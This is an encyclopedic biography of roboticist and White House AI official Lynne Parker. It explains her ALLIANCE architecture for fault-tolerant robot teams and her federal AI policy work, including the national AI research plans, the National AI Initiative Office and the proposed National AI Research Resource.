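# Lynne Parker: robotics researcher and White House AI official

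## Her education, university career and honors

Lynne E. Parker is an American computer scientist who worked first on robots and later on government policy for artificial intelligence (AI). As a doctoral student she designed ALLIANCE, a software architecture that lets a team of robots divide up tasks and keep working when one breaks down. From 2015 she held a series of federal posts, most of them in the White House, under Republican and Democratic presidents. She left government in August 2025, announcing that she was returning to retirement in Tennessee, according to MeriTalk's *Lynne Parker Departs White House OSTP*.

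| Date | Degree or post |
|---|---|
| 1983 | Bachelor's degree, Tennessee Technological University; first job at Oak Ridge, Tennessee |
| 1988 | Master's degree, University of Tennessee |
| 1994 | PhD, Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT); return to Oak Ridge National Laboratory |
| 2002 | Joins the faculty of the University of Tennessee, Knoxville |
| 2015–2016 | Division director, National Science Foundation |
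| 2018 | Interim dean of engineering, University of Tennessee |
| 2018–2022 | White House: assistant director for AI, then deputy US chief technology officer (2019) and founding director of the National AI Initiative Office (2021) |
| From September 2022 | Director of the AI Tennessee Initiative, University of Tennessee, until she retires from the university |
| January–August 2025 | White House: executive director of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology; also principal deputy director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy |

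The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) advises the president on science and technology and coordinates the work of the federal agencies, which run their own research programs and hold their own budgets. The Senate must approve its director, who often also serves as the president's science adviser, a role that doesn't require Senate approval (Physics World, *Trump nominates AI experts for key science positions*, 2025).

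Parker ran the National Science Foundation (NSF) division responsible for AI, robotics and the study of how people use computers. The NSF is an independent federal agency that funds research, mostly through grants to universities. Researchers send in proposals, outside experts review them, and NSF staff decide which to fund.

The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) is a panel of scientists, engineers and executives from outside government who advise the president. The members have other jobs, so an executive director organizes the council's work. In a statement reprinted in KnoxTNToday's *Dr. Lynne Parker returning to White House*, Donald Trump said the new council would advise on "critical issues like Artificial Intelligence."

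Parker first went to the White House in 2018 on a detail, an arrangement in which a professor does government work for a limited time but keeps the university post. Universities and federal agencies usually arrange details under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which allows them for two years with an extension of up to two more and leaves the university and the agency to agree on who pays the salary. The National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Lynne Parker Biography* describes her as "detailing to OSTP" from her professorship. The Associated Press article *Tennessee professor leaving interim dean job for White House* reported that she would stay on at Knoxville as a professor and as research adviser to the engineering college.

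### From Knoxville to MIT and back to Oak Ridge

Parker is from Knoxville and went to Powell High School in the surrounding county. In *Lynne Parker's Cooperative Robots*, a 2000 profile in the Oak Ridge laboratory's magazine, ORNL Review, she said that she had always liked math and science, and that her father, a civil engineer, suggested computer science because it combined them. She graduated from Tennessee Tech in 1983. She recalled in the university's *Alumni Q&A* (2023) that AI at that time "seemed rather science fiction."

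ORNL's *Parker named to editorial board of mechanical engineering journal* dates her start at Oak Ridge to 1983, when she became a computing analyst at Y-12, the nuclear weapons plant near the laboratory. She came to robotics later, through an AI course she took as a master's student at the University of Tennessee. Her teacher, Chuck Weisbin, directed the laboratory's Center for Engineering Science Advanced Research, which then offered her a job. Biographies that say she joined Oak Ridge as a graduate student refer to this second job.

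The center had one robot and was building another. Parker expected to return there after her doctorate, so she left for MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory in 1989 already thinking about the practical problem of getting two robots to work together. She told ORNL Review that most people in the field thought getting one robot to finish a task was ambitious enough. She saw an advantage in having several, because one could take over when another failed.

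Robohub's *Lynne Parker* records that the roboticist Rodney Brooks supervised her PhD and that she minored in brain and cognitive science. Her 1994 dissertation, *Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Cooperation*, set out ALLIANCE. ("Heterogeneous" means that the robots in a team have different abilities.) NIST and the UN's telecommunications agency, in ITU's *Lynne Parker*, both call it the world's first PhD dissertation on multi-robot systems. But the two biographies use almost the same wording, so they probably draw on one text, very possibly Parker's own, and should count as a single source.

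She returned to Oak Ridge in 1994, joining the Computer Science and Mathematics Division, where she eventually led the computational intelligence group and became a Distinguished Research and Development Staff Member. By 2000 she was working with four wheeled robots, named Ada, Alexandra, Edith and Grace after women who pioneered computing. In one project she gave them cameras, lasers, sonar and a radio link and had them learn how to keep as many moving targets in view as possible. The behavior they learned beat random movement but not a rule Parker had written by hand, in which targets attract robots and robots repel one another, so that the team quickly spreads out and closes in on the targets. She told ORNL Review that the handwritten rule was the faster solution, and she considered getting robots to learn from each other one of her biggest challenges.

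Parker also worked on projects for paying customers at Oak Ridge. She and her colleagues simulated a fleet of driverless bulldozers for Caterpillar, the maker of construction machinery. The bulldozers would clear coal from surface mines under the direction of one person in another vehicle. She was also writing software for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to coordinate small surveillance robots that could enter a building and send back pictures. Some of the robots were light enough to throw over a fence.

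### The University of Tennessee

Parker moved to the University of Tennessee in 2002 and founded the Distributed Intelligence Laboratory that August. "Distributed" means that the intelligence sits in several separate machines or programs rather than in one central computer. According to its *Company Profile*, the laboratory studied multi-robot teams, sensor networks and software agents that have to cooperate in conditions they cannot know well in advance and that change as they work.

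Much of the laboratory's work aimed to spare engineers the tedious job of planning how each team of robots would do each task. In most multi-robot systems of the time, a roboticist had to specify this in advance and start again when the team or task changed. Parker's group wrote software that worked it out automatically, according to Robohub's *Teams and Tasks with Lynne Parker* (2013). Robots could share sensor data or abilities to finish tasks that none of them could do alone. The group hoped one framework would work for many teams, including teams that robots join or leave partway through.

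The group also studied teams that included people. Because giving a robot orders takes effort, Parker wanted robots that could infer what to do from the person beside them. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), the main professional body for electrical engineers, recorded an oral history with her. The summary in IEEE.tv's *Robotics History* describes her main work as developing robots that infer what is needed without a human command. She also spoke in that interview about the barriers young women face in entering computing. She told Tennessee Tech that building a robot is mostly mechanical or electrical engineering, whereas controlling one is partly AI, and that she had been interested in how to use AI "to make a robot smart."

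Her publications run from 1987 to 2023. The author database entry *Lynne E. Parker* lists at least 107 papers. *Lynne E. Parker, Ph.D*, a biography from the East Tennessee Economic Council, a regional business group, lists more than 140 peer-reviewed papers and was written after she left the White House. Such a gap is normal because these databases seldom cover every venue.

Parker advised the government as a professor well before she took a government job. According to *Dr. Lynne E. Parker*, a profile from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, she belonged to the 2004–2005 class of the Defense Science Study Group, which introduces academic scientists to military problems. She later served on National Research Council panels that reviewed the Army Research Laboratory's work on information science, vehicles and armor, and on a committee that studied the use of persistent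 surveillance against roadside bombs.

At the university, she was founding director of the Center for Intelligent Systems and Machine Learning and, by 2013, associate head of the Department of Electrical Engineering and Computer Science. After her term as a division director at NSF, she became associate dean for faculty affairs and engagement in the Tickle College of Engineering. CNAS dates the NSF term to 2015 to 2016, while Tennessee Tech dates it to 2015 to 2017. The later end date may include her work as an expert for NSF, which she continued as associate dean, according to ITU's biography.

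In May 2018 the university's president removed the Knoxville chancellor, Beverly Davenport, and made the engineering dean, Wayne Davis, interim chancellor, Associated Press (2018) reported. Parker replaced Davis as interim dean. She held the post for only part of that year before OSTP made her its assistant director for AI. Mark Dean, a former IBM engineer who holds three of the nine original patents on the personal computer, succeeded her, according to Black Engineer's *BEYA's Mark Dean named int. engineering dean*. Her tenure was so short that it would be hard to credit or blame her for much that happened in the college.

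### Editorships and conferences

Parker was editor-in chief of the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society's Conference Editorial Board by December 2013, when Robohub listed her posts. The board handles peer review for the International Conference on Robotics and Automation, the society's own conference and the field's leading meeting. Roboticists publish much of their best work at conferences, which review papers much as journals do. The board's editors pass each paper to an associate editor, who finds reviewers, weighs their reports and recommends whether to accept it. As editor-in-chief, Parker was responsible for keeping this process fair and consistent.

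She was general chair of the 2015 conference, a post that NIST and ITU both list. A general chair is responsible for the whole meeting, including its budget, venue and organizing team, while a program committee chooses the papers. The society's members had also elected her to its governing body, the Administrative Committee.

Robohub listed her as senior editor of *IEEE Transactions on Robotics*, a title NIST gives simply as editor, and as associate editor of *IEEE Intelligent Systems* and *Swarm Intelligence*. At *Transactions on Robotics* she supervised the review of articles but did not run the journal, which is the editor-in-chief's job. While at Oak Ridge, she had also joined the editorial board of a new mechanical engineering journal. The laboratory said she would check papers for validity, suggest improvements and help publicize the journal. Editors at this level are mostly unpaid.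 The society later gave her its Distinguished Service Award, which NIST lists without a year.

### Honors

The reasons for Parker's honors changed with her career, and the early ones were for her work on robots. On April 12, 2000, she received the Presidential Early Career Award for Scientists and Engineers. ORNL Review said the award was for pioneering contributions to cooperative robotics, while ITU ties it more narrowly to her dissertation research. She was one of 60 recipients, five of them from Department of Energy laboratories. Neal Lane, President Clinton's science adviser and the head of OSTP, presented the award at the White House, and Energy Secretary Bill Richardson gave her the department's own early career award the same day. IEEE made her a Fellow in 2010 "for contributions to distributed and heterogeneous multi-robot systems."

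The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) elected Parker a Fellow in 2018, in its section for information, computing and communication. CRA's *AAAS Honors 2018 Elected Fellows* gives only the reason shared by the whole class, "extraordinary achievements in advancing science," which could cover her robotics research, her federal work or both. She is also a Distinguished Member of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the world's largest computing society. Distinguished Members need at least 15 years of professional experience and significant accomplishments. Up to a tenth of ACM members may hold that grade, and the higher grade of Fellow is for the top 1 percent (ACM, 2018). Parker was not among the 49 Distinguished Members named in 2018, but she had the title by September 2021, when NIST last updated her biography.

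The first of Parker's honors to mention policy was the 2020 George Saridis Leadership Award, which the Robotics and Automation Society also gave to Peter Corke and John Hollerbach that year. The award is for "exceptional leadership and dedication" that benefits the field, according to Northwestern University's *Kevin Lynch Receives the George Saridis Leadership Award in Robotics and Automation*. The society credited Parker with foundational research on multi-robot systems and with leadership in both its conferences and "US national AI policy." Of all the citations from 2009 to 2025 in IEEE Robotics and Automation Society's *IEEE RAS George Saridis Leadership Award in Robotics and Automation*, hers is the only one to mention government policy. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) made her a Fellow in 2022 for research in distributed robotics and leadership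 in AI policy. University of Tennessee, Knoxville's *Parker Named AAAI Fellow; Stanford Follows Dream of Working with Animals* announced her election. Her two Tennessee universities have also honored her. Tennessee Tech named her a Computer Scientist of Distinction in 2014, and the University of Tennessee named her a Distinguished Alumna in 2025.

The Computing Research Association (CRA) gave Parker its 2023 Distinguished Service Award for her policy work alone, not for her robotics research. CRA represents university departments and laboratories that do computing research, and it gives the award for service in areas such as government affairs and professional societies. It cited her six years in federal posts, during which she started research programs at NSF, co-led the national plan for AI research in 2016, and served as the White House lead on AI.

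## How her ALLIANCE system made robot teams cooperate

Parker designed ALLIANCE for teams of about two to ten robots with different abilities working on one mission. The design assumes that a camera, gripper or radio link may fail without warning, and that the robot may be unable to report the failure. No lead robot or central computer assigns the tasks. Parker described ALLIANCE in her MIT thesis, *Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Cooperation* (1994), and in a 1998 journal paper, *ALLIANCE*.

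The thesis opens with the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear accident, where people did nearly all of the containment work and many of them died. A German remote-controlled robot failed immediately, presumably because of the radiation. The most useful machine was a toy car carrying a video camera. Parker argued that robots would need much better control software, as well as protection from radiation, before a team of them could take over such work.

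Many researchers at the time were studying swarms, large groups of identical robots that each follow simple rules. A swarm suits a repetitive job with no deadline, such as cleaning a parking lot or collecting rocks on Mars. Parker's missions involved several distinct tasks, and not every robot could do every task, so it mattered which robot did what.

Researchers who worked on cooperating software programs usually assigned tasks by negotiation. One program announces a task, others bid for it, and the announcer picks one of the bidders. Parker objected that these schemes tend to assume that the winner will finish the job, or that some outside monitor will notice if it doesn't. Her thesis describes two robots that agree to take one task each. One has a mechanical fault that neither can detect, so it keeps trying to do its task. The other finishes its own task and could do the remaining one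 too, but it stops because they agreed that the broken robot would do that one, and the mission never ends.

ALLIANCE requires little of the robots. Each must have some chance of detecting the effects of its own actions and of learning what its teammates are doing. Parker did not assume perfect sensors, a reliable radio link or a shared store of knowledge about the world. She assumed that robots do not lie or work against each other, which excludes contests between opposing teams, such as robot soccer. The tasks must also be largely independent. One may have to come before another, but none may undo another's results.

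### How a robot chooses a task

Parker built on the behavior-based approach of her supervisor, Rodney Brooks, in which a robot runs many small programs at once. Each program links certain sensor readings to certain motor commands, and higher-level programs can block or override lower-level ones. This works well for activities that a robot can combine, such as exploring a room and avoiding obstacles, but it doesn't determine which of two incompatible jobs the robot should do.

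ALLIANCE groups the programs for each job into a *behavior set*, and only one behavior set can be active on a robot at a time. Basic programs such as collision avoidance usually keep running. Each behavior set is controlled by a program called a *motivational behavior*, which calculates a number representing the robot's motivation to do that job. When the number passes a threshold, the program switches on its behavior set and blocks the robot's others.

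Each robot also broadcasts its current task at regular intervals. The messages need no reply, and the robots never negotiate. Parker used these broadcasts because robots with 1990s sensors could rarely tell what another robot was doing by observing it.

Two features make the team respond to failure. *Impatience* raises a robot's motivation to do a task that remains undone, so that it eventually takes over from a failing teammate. *Acquiescence* makes a robot give up a task it is failing at. Parker cautioned in her thesis that words such as "want" and "think" were convenient for describing the robots from outside but usually did not reflect how they worked inside.

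For one robot and one behavior set, the formula is:

m(0) = 0

m(t) = [m(t − 1) + impatience(t)] × sensory feedback(t) × activity suppression(t) × impatience reset(t) × acquiescence(t)

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| m(t) | The robot's motivation at time step t |
| Impatience | The amount added at each step: a slow rate while the robot still makes allowance for a teammate that is broadcasting that it is doing the task, and a fast rate otherwise |
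| Sensory feedback | 1 if the robot's sensors or memory indicate that the task needs doing, otherwise 0 |
| Activity suppression | 0 if another behavior set is active on the same robot, otherwise 1 |
| Impatience reset | 0 when the robot first receives a message that a particular teammate is doing the task, otherwise 1 |
| Acquiescence | 0 when the robot gives up the task, otherwise 1 |
| Threshold, θ | The level of motivation above which the behavior set becomes active |

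The last four terms in the formula work as switches. If any of them is 0, the motivation resets to 0. Each teammate can trigger the impatience reset only once, because otherwise a robot that kept failing at a task and kept announcing it could hold up the mission forever.

Two time limits govern acquiescence. After the shorter one, a robot gives up its task if a teammate has started on it. After the longer one, it gives up even if no teammate has, so that it can try something more useful. If a teammate sends no message for a set period, the robot treats it as out of action.

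### The truck example

Parker illustrated the mechanism with two robots, A and B, unloading a truck. Either robot can carry boxes from the truck to a temporary storage spot, or from there to one of two conveyor belts. A starts by unloading the truck, while B moves boxes from storage to the belts. Then A's camera gets dirty and A can no longer find the boxes, but it keeps trying and broadcasting that it is unloading. Soon B has nothing left to move.

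The numbers that follow are invented. Suppose the threshold is 100 and B takes A's messages into account for 30 steps. During those steps, B's motivation to unload the truck rises by 2 per step, and afterward it rises by 10 per step. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose A's camera is dirty from the start and B is idle throughout. A's first message sets B's motivation to 0 at step 0.

| Step | Added at this step | B's motivation |
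|---|---|---|
| 0 | Reset | 0 |
| 10 | 2 | 20 |
| 30 | 2 | 60 |
| 31 | 10 | 70 |
| 34 | 10 | 100 |
| 35 | 10 | 110 |

B's motivation reaches the threshold at step 34 and passes it at step 35, when B starts unloading the truck and broadcasts that it is doing so. A then gives up that task if it has tried for long enough. A may turn to the conveyor belts, where it will probably fail because its camera is still dirty, or it may stop altogether.

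If A had sent no messages, B would have begun at step 11. The extra 24 steps gave A a chance to do the job. Even if B had made allowance for A indefinitely, its motivation would have kept growing at the slow rate and passed 100 at step 51.

### The robot experiments

Parker tested ALLIANCE by running a mock hazardous waste cleanup more than 50 times. The robots were R-2s, small wheeled machines made by IS Robotics, with grippers and infrared sensors. In the thesis version, the "waste" was ten pucks, each two inches across, in a walled area 26 feet by 12. The team had to find the pucks and carry them to a safe place. About every four minutes, a robot also had to go to the room's entrance to report, which it simulated by playing a tune on its buzzer.

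The 1998 paper describes a version with two spills and three robots, GREEN, BLUE and GOLD. The robots had only a rough description of where the spills were, so one of them had to measure the room and calculate the positions. Nobody had assigned this or any other role in advance. In a typical run without failures, GREEN located the spills by following the walls while the others waited. GREEN then moved the left spill, BLUE moved the right one and GOLD made the progress reports.

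Parker then prevented GREEN from finding the spills. BLUE's motivation rose until it took over the task, and GREEN gave it up. BLUE's side sensors had broken in earlier runs and it could not follow walls, so it used a less reliable method, driving in each of four directions for a fixed time. In another run, Parker removed BLUE while it was moving the right-hand spill. GOLD took over that spill, which left no robot free to report, so GREEN and GOLD interrupted their work from time to time to do it. When Parker removed GOLD instead, the remaining two robots again had to share the reporting.

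*Adaptive Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Teams* describes another test, in which robots pushed a box too long and heavy for one robot to push from the middle. Parker divided the job into two repeating tasks, a short push at the left end and a short push at the right. After the start, a robot could push one end only if the other end had just been pushed. The test began with two R-2s, one at each end.

During one run Parker picked up an R-2 and switched it off. After five to eight seconds the other R-2 moved to the unattended end, pushed there, and then alternated between the two ends. When she returned the first robot, its partner went back to pushing only one end.

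In another run she replaced one R-2 with Genghis-II, a six-legged robot that pushed more slowly. The remaining R-2 pushed less often, and the box stayed roughly straight. The R-2 had to wait for Genghis-II to finish each push, and its impatience to take over the other end rose more slowly than it did with another R-2 as its partner. Parker then removed the R-2 too. Genghis-II could not find its way to the other end of the box, so it switched to a behavior set called "go-home" and walked away.

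Parker ran the box-pushing test more than 30 times. Both papers describe typical runs and give no success rates, so they show that the mechanism can work on real robots but not how reliably. Most of the failures were easy for the other robots to detect, since a robot that is switched off or carried away stops broadcasting. The run in which she obstructed GREEN was a harder test, because GREEN kept trying to do a task it could not finish.

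### What the proof guarantees

Parker also proved that, under certain conditions, an ALLIANCE team will finish its mission unless a robot fails. At least one robot must be able to do each task. All impatience rates must be above zero, and the threshold must be finite. A robot that works on a task for long enough must reduce the remaining work by at least some fixed amount, unless it has failed at that task. No robot may add to the work.

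As long as a task remains unfinished, an idle robot's motivation to take one on keeps rising and must eventually pass the threshold for acting. Each sufficiently long attempt completes at least a fixed amount of work. Because the total work is finite, the robots must finish after a finite number of attempts, even if they keep taking the task over from one another.

If a robot fails, only the tasks it was built to do, and those that depend on them, can remain undone. Those tasks may still make up most of the mission. Parker gives the example of five robots that can move a spill and report progress, and a sixth that can only find it. If the sixth breaks before finding the spill, the other five can't start their work.

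Under the same conditions, the robots are still guaranteed to finish without radio or any knowledge of each other's actions, though they may waste time and energy. But the proof gives no time limit for finishing, and it excludes robots that make matters worse. Parker acknowledged in a footnote that a malfunctioning robot could scatter the waste it had already collected.

### Limits and the learning version

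Parker conceded that ALLIANCE may lose some efficiency because its robots do not agree on a division of work in advance. But she argued that this makes the team more robust, since each robot can switch tasks whenever something goes wrong. She suspected that combining negotiation with motivation would bring the benefits of both, but left that to later research.

Parker called the restriction to independent tasks the system's main weakness. Her example is two cleaning robots that spill garbage on the floor as they empty the trash. They should empty the trash first, but ALLIANCE cannot determine this. Unless a person specifies the order, or the settings happen to produce it, the robots may clean the floor twice. Parker said this had not been a serious problem in the applications she had tried, which she had chosen herself.

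Someone also has to set the impatience rates and time limits. Robots switch back and forth between tasks if the limits are too short, and waste time on tasks they cannot do if the limits are too long. Parker reported that she had little trouble finding good values by hand, but she designed the system, and other users may find it harder.

Her extended version, L-ALLIANCE (the L is for "learning"), sets these values from experience. Each robot records how long it and its teammates take on the tasks it can do itself. It estimates the time for a task as the average of recent attempts plus one standard deviation, to allow for variation. A robot then makes allowance for a teammate working on a task for as long as the robot would expect to need, and it works on its own task for that same expected time before it will yield to another robot.

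The slow impatience rate is the threshold divided by that time. In the truck example, this would be 100 ÷ 30, or about 3.3 per step instead of 2, so B would take over almost as soon as A's 30 steps ran out.

L-ALLIANCE also affects the order in which a robot does its tasks. A robot starts with the tasks that it expects to do better than any teammate and that no other robot is doing, longest first. It then moves on to the other tasks it can do, shortest first. In the cleanup experiments, the learning system identified which robots could no longer follow walls because of broken sensors. L-ALLIANCE also assumes that if conditions change while a robot is working, that robot caused the change. This assumption is questionable because a robot can get credit or blame for something it did not cause.

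### Was it the first thesis on robot teams?

The "world's first" claim in Parker's official biographies and on IEEE.tv is plausible but unproven. She submitted her thesis on January 7, 1994, only four months before a close rival, Maja Matarić, completed *Interaction and Intelligent Behavior*. Matarić worked in the same MIT laboratory, also under Brooks, and her research included making groups of real robots spread out, gather and move as a flock.

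Students elsewhere had written about robot groups before either of them. Beni and Wang (1993), in *Swarm Intelligence in Cellular Robotic Systems*, cite a 1988 master's thesis from the University of California, Santa Barbara, on the "pairing problem" in a system of many robots. The thesis was not for a doctorate, so it does not refute the claim. But several other groups were publishing on robot teams by the early 1990s, and a doctoral student in one of them could have finished earlier.

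Parker makes a narrower claim in the thesis, that she knew of no other system that had combined fault tolerance, reliability, adaptivity and efficiency on teams of real robots. ETEC's October 2025 biography of her no longer calls the thesis the first and instead describes it as "a seminal contribution to the field," which is easier to defend.

### Later work and classification

Parker continued to develop ALLIANCE at Oak Ridge. By 2000 her four robots could move in formation and pass a baton to one another over a series of barriers, according to ORNL Review.

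In 2004 Matarić and Brian Gerkey published a taxonomy of methods for assigning tasks to robots. They placed ALLIANCE among the methods in which each robot does one task at a time, each task needs only one robot, and robots choose their current task without scheduling later ones. The box-pushing test fits only because Parker had divided a two-robot job into short pushes that one robot could do alone.

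## Building federal AI coordination, 2015 to 2022

Parker distributed research money in her first federal post, while her later White House posts gave her more say over national policy but almost no money to distribute. NSF chose her in July 2014 to direct its Division of Information and Intelligent Systems, and she started in January 2015, as Drobnis reported in *National Science Foundation Appoints New Director* (2014). The division's work includes data science as well as AI, according to the University of Rochester's *Professor Kautz named NSF Division Director* (2018), which announced a later director.

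The division director approves the proposals the staff choose, divides the money among programs, and works with other agencies. Parker's predecessor, Howard Wactlar, had helped start several joint programs, including the National Robotics Initiative.

### The national research plans

By 2016 many federal agencies were funding AI research, each for its own purposes. In May the Obama administration announced a new AI subcommittee of the National Science and Technology Council, through which the White House coordinates science across departments. On June 15 the subcommittee asked the officials who coordinate federal computing research to write a national plan, according to the council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016). A task force of agency staff finished the plan in four months, and its transmittal letter is dated October 13.

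Parker led the task force jointly with Jason Matheny, then head of IARPA, which funds research for the intelligence agencies. ITU says she "co-led" it, but ETEC gives her too much of the credit by saying she "led" the work.

The 2016 plan had seven strategies, and later editions added two:

1. Invest in long-term AI research.
2. Develop ways for people and AI to work together.
3. Understand and address AI's ethical, legal and social effects.
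4. Make AI systems safe and secure.
5. Create shared public datasets and test environments.
6. Measure AI with standards and benchmarks.
7. Find out what workforce AI research needs.
8. Expand partnerships between government and industry (added in 2019).
9. Coordinate international research (added in 2023).

The safety strategy called for research on explaining AI decisions, checking that systems behave as intended and protecting them from attack. Unlike most government documents of the time, it also covered the longer-term problem of keeping the goals of very capable systems, including any that might rewrite their own software, in line with human values.

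The plan set priorities for the whole government, but each agency kept control of its own research program. In August 2018, the month Parker arrived at the White House, the Trump administration ordered a revision. Officials asked the public and the agencies whether the priorities still held, and the National Science and Technology Council kept all seven. The main addition, in June 2019, was the strategy on partnerships. Federal News Network credits Parker with leading the work on the first plan and its updates. The National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023) came out after she had left.

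Three administrations kept the same core list, which is unusual in AI policy. But the strategies are so broad that an agency could support all of them without giving up any of its existing work.

### Assistant director for AI, 2018–2019

Parker joined OSTP as its assistant director for AI. *Lynne E Parker (Dr)*, a biography from the IIC, a communications policy group, describes her as the White House lead for AI policy. It says she helped lead the development of the executive order Trump signed on February 11, 2019, to create the American AI Initiative, and that she then oversaw its implementation.

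The order directed agencies to invest more in AI research, open federal data and computers to researchers, set technical standards, train workers and cooperate with allies. It provided no new money, so agencies were to give AI priority within their existing budgets. The administration later proposed doubling federal spending on AI research, but only Congress could appropriate the funds.

### Deputy chief technology officer, from 2019

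In November 2019 Parker and Winter Casey became deputy US chief technology officers, according to FedScoop's *White House Deputy CTO and National AI Director Lynne Parker to step* (2022). They worked under Michael Kratsios, the chief technology officer. Kratsios and Parker ran the American AI Initiative. In February 2020 they signed the letter introducing a one-year report on the initiative, in which they said the administration had made "critical progress," MeriTalk reported.

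According to VentureBeat's *What this bald eagle and neural network depiction have to do with* (2021), Parker also negotiated US membership in the Global Partnership on AI, a group of governments that Canada and France proposed in 2018. Sources credit her personally with few other results from these years.

Parker worked with others on two sets of guidance that followed at the end of 2020. The first, issued in November, covered how agencies should regulate private companies' use of AI. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which prepares the president's budget and reviews agencies' rules, issued it after working with OSTP and other White House offices. OMB told agencies to weigh costs, benefits and risks, protect safety and fairness, and avoid rules that needlessly slowed innovation. Where possible, agencies were to consider alternatives to regulation, such as sandboxes, in which companies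 try out a product under a regulator's supervision. They had until May 2021 to submit plans.

The second was an executive order that Trump signed in December on the government's own use of AI. It set nine principles, including that systems should be lawful, accurate, secure and understandable, and it required agencies to list the ways they used AI. It exempted military and intelligence systems.

### The National AI Initiative Office

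Congress created NAIIO through the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which it attached to the annual defense bill. Trump vetoed the bill over an unrelated issue, lawmakers' refusal to end internet companies' legal protection for what users post. Congress overrode him, and the act became law on January 1, 2021. Eleven days later the White House opened the office with Parker as founding director, according to FedScoop's *National AI Initiative Office launched by White House*. In its announcement, the White House presented the law as proof of bipartisan support for Trump's AI policy and did not mention the veto.

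A committee of agency officials does most of the formal coordinating, and NAIIO serves as its staff. The U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* sets out the rules. The director of OSTP co-chairs the committee with an official from the Commerce Department, NSF or the Energy Department, which rotate annually. The White House gave this role to its existing Select Committee on AI, which also oversees NAIIO, according to ACM SIGAI's *OSTP News* (2021). The committee must update the national research plan at least every three years and propose a combined AI budget to OMB each year.

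NAIIO prepares the committee's work and answers questions from agencies, companies, universities and states about federal AI activities. It consults outside groups, including civil rights and disability organizations, and helps agencies use one another's research results.

Suppose NSF and the Energy Department each plan to pay for a large collection of climate data for training AI. NAIIO's staff can spot the overlap, bring the agencies together and help them draft a joint budget proposal. If the Energy Department would rather go ahead alone, NAIIO can't stop it, but OMB could cut the item from the department's request, or Congress could refuse to fund it.

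Congress gave NAIIO no budget of its own and no power to regulate companies, give orders to agencies or move money between them. Each year, OSTP must estimate what the office needs and report what each agency has agreed to contribute. Agencies can also lend it staff. OSTP has little to spare, with about $8 million and an estimated 33 full-time positions for 2026, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026).

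In October 2021 Parker described NAIIO's work at an event recorded in the Brookings Institution's *Aligning Technology Governance with Democratic Values* (2021). She said the government had launched 18 AI research institutes, with participants in 40 states and $360 million in funding over five years. NAIIO helped to coordinate this work but did not pay for it. NSF led the program with money from other agencies and companies, and had announced the first institutes in 2020, before NAIIO existed.

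The law that created NAIIO was still in force in 2026, and the initiative the office serves does not expire until January 2031. In January 2026 the House committee responsible for the law was preparing to renew it, according to the House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), which describes OSTP as the initiative's coordinator. It is unclear how much of NAIIO remained as a separate office within OSTP. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported in June that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, who both rank far above the director of NAIIO, had clashed over the administration's response to AI.

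### The National AI Research Resource

In the same law, Congress ordered a study of a National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a shared supply of computing power, data and tools. University researchers could rarely afford the computing that large technology companies used. Congress wanted to know whether a public alternative was feasible and, if so, who should own it, how it should work and what it would cost. NSF and OSTP formed a task force of twelve people from government, universities and private organizations, with authority only to write a plan. It began work in June 2021, with Parker as co-chair for OSTP and another co-chair from NSF.

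The task force published an interim report in May 2022, while Parker was still co-chair, and its final report in January 2023, five months after she left. It proposed that NSF house the program, that a committee of federal agencies set its direction, and that an independent organization run it day to day. The operator would pay for time on a mix of supercomputers and commercial cloud services instead of building one giant computer. Researchers would reach these resources, along with datasets and training, through a single website. Researchers and students at US universities and nonprofits would have access, as would some small companies with federal research grants.

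The task force put the cost at $2.6 billion over six years, including $2.25 billion for computing, data and other resources. That averages about $433 million a year. According to the House Science Committee, the Trump administration requested $655 million for all of NSF's AI work in 2027, so a full NAIRR would take up about two-thirds of that request.

NSF started a smaller pilot in 2024 that gives researchers and teachers computing time and data, partly through partnerships with technology companies. In 2025 it announced plans for an operations center. The proposed CREATE AI Act would establish NAIRR permanently. The House Science Committee approved one version in 2024, and members introduced another, H.R. 2385, in 2025. The committee had the newer bill on its agenda in June 2026, when it passed several AI bills. If Congress passes the act, lawmakers would still have to fund it separately,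 and the administration has asked them to cut NSF's total budget for 2027 by more than half.

### Her views on risk and regulation

Parker spoke about European regulation at a Fortune magazine conference in November 2021. Reilly (2021), in *White House A.I. director says U.S. should model Europe's approach to regulation*, quoted her as calling the EU's AI Act, then still a draft, "a very good comprehensive approach that the U.S. should consider." The headline overstates this, since she did not say that the United States should copy the act. Reilly also wrote that Parker considered a US vision for AI regulation similar to Europe's privacy law "a must," which was Reilly's phrase. In the quotation that follows, Parker objected to "a patchwork of regulatory approaches" and called for democracies to work together. ASME's *Director of the National AI Initiative Office Shares the Administration's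 AI Priorities* also says she explained how the US could follow Europe, but it relies on quotations that also appear in Reilly's article.

Two weeks earlier, at the Brookings event, Parker had presented the 2020 OMB guidance, which favors separate rules for each sector over "a one-size-fits-all approach." The EU's draft was a single law for many sectors, with stricter rules for riskier uses. Her two statements are compatible if she wanted regulators in each field to write their own rules from shared principles. At Brookings she said countries largely agreed on the principles and now had to work out how to apply them, though not all in the same way. She spoke for an administration both times, so her private opinion may have differed.

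Her main argument for regulation was that people won't use technology they don't trust, so the right rules could encourage innovation. She told the Fortune audience that politicians differed mostly in emphasis, with some more worried about harm and others about losing the benefits of AI, and that people across the spectrum saw the need for balance.

Parker thought the need to explain an AI system's decisions depended on what was at stake. A system that threatened no one's life or civil rights might not need a detailed explanation. She compared AI to medicines that doctors prescribe because they work, even though nobody fully understands how. The comparison has a weakness, because regulators require clinical trials before a drug goes on sale, and most AI products face no such test. She acknowledged that the most accurate systems were often the hardest to understand and hoped that research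 would remove this trade-off.

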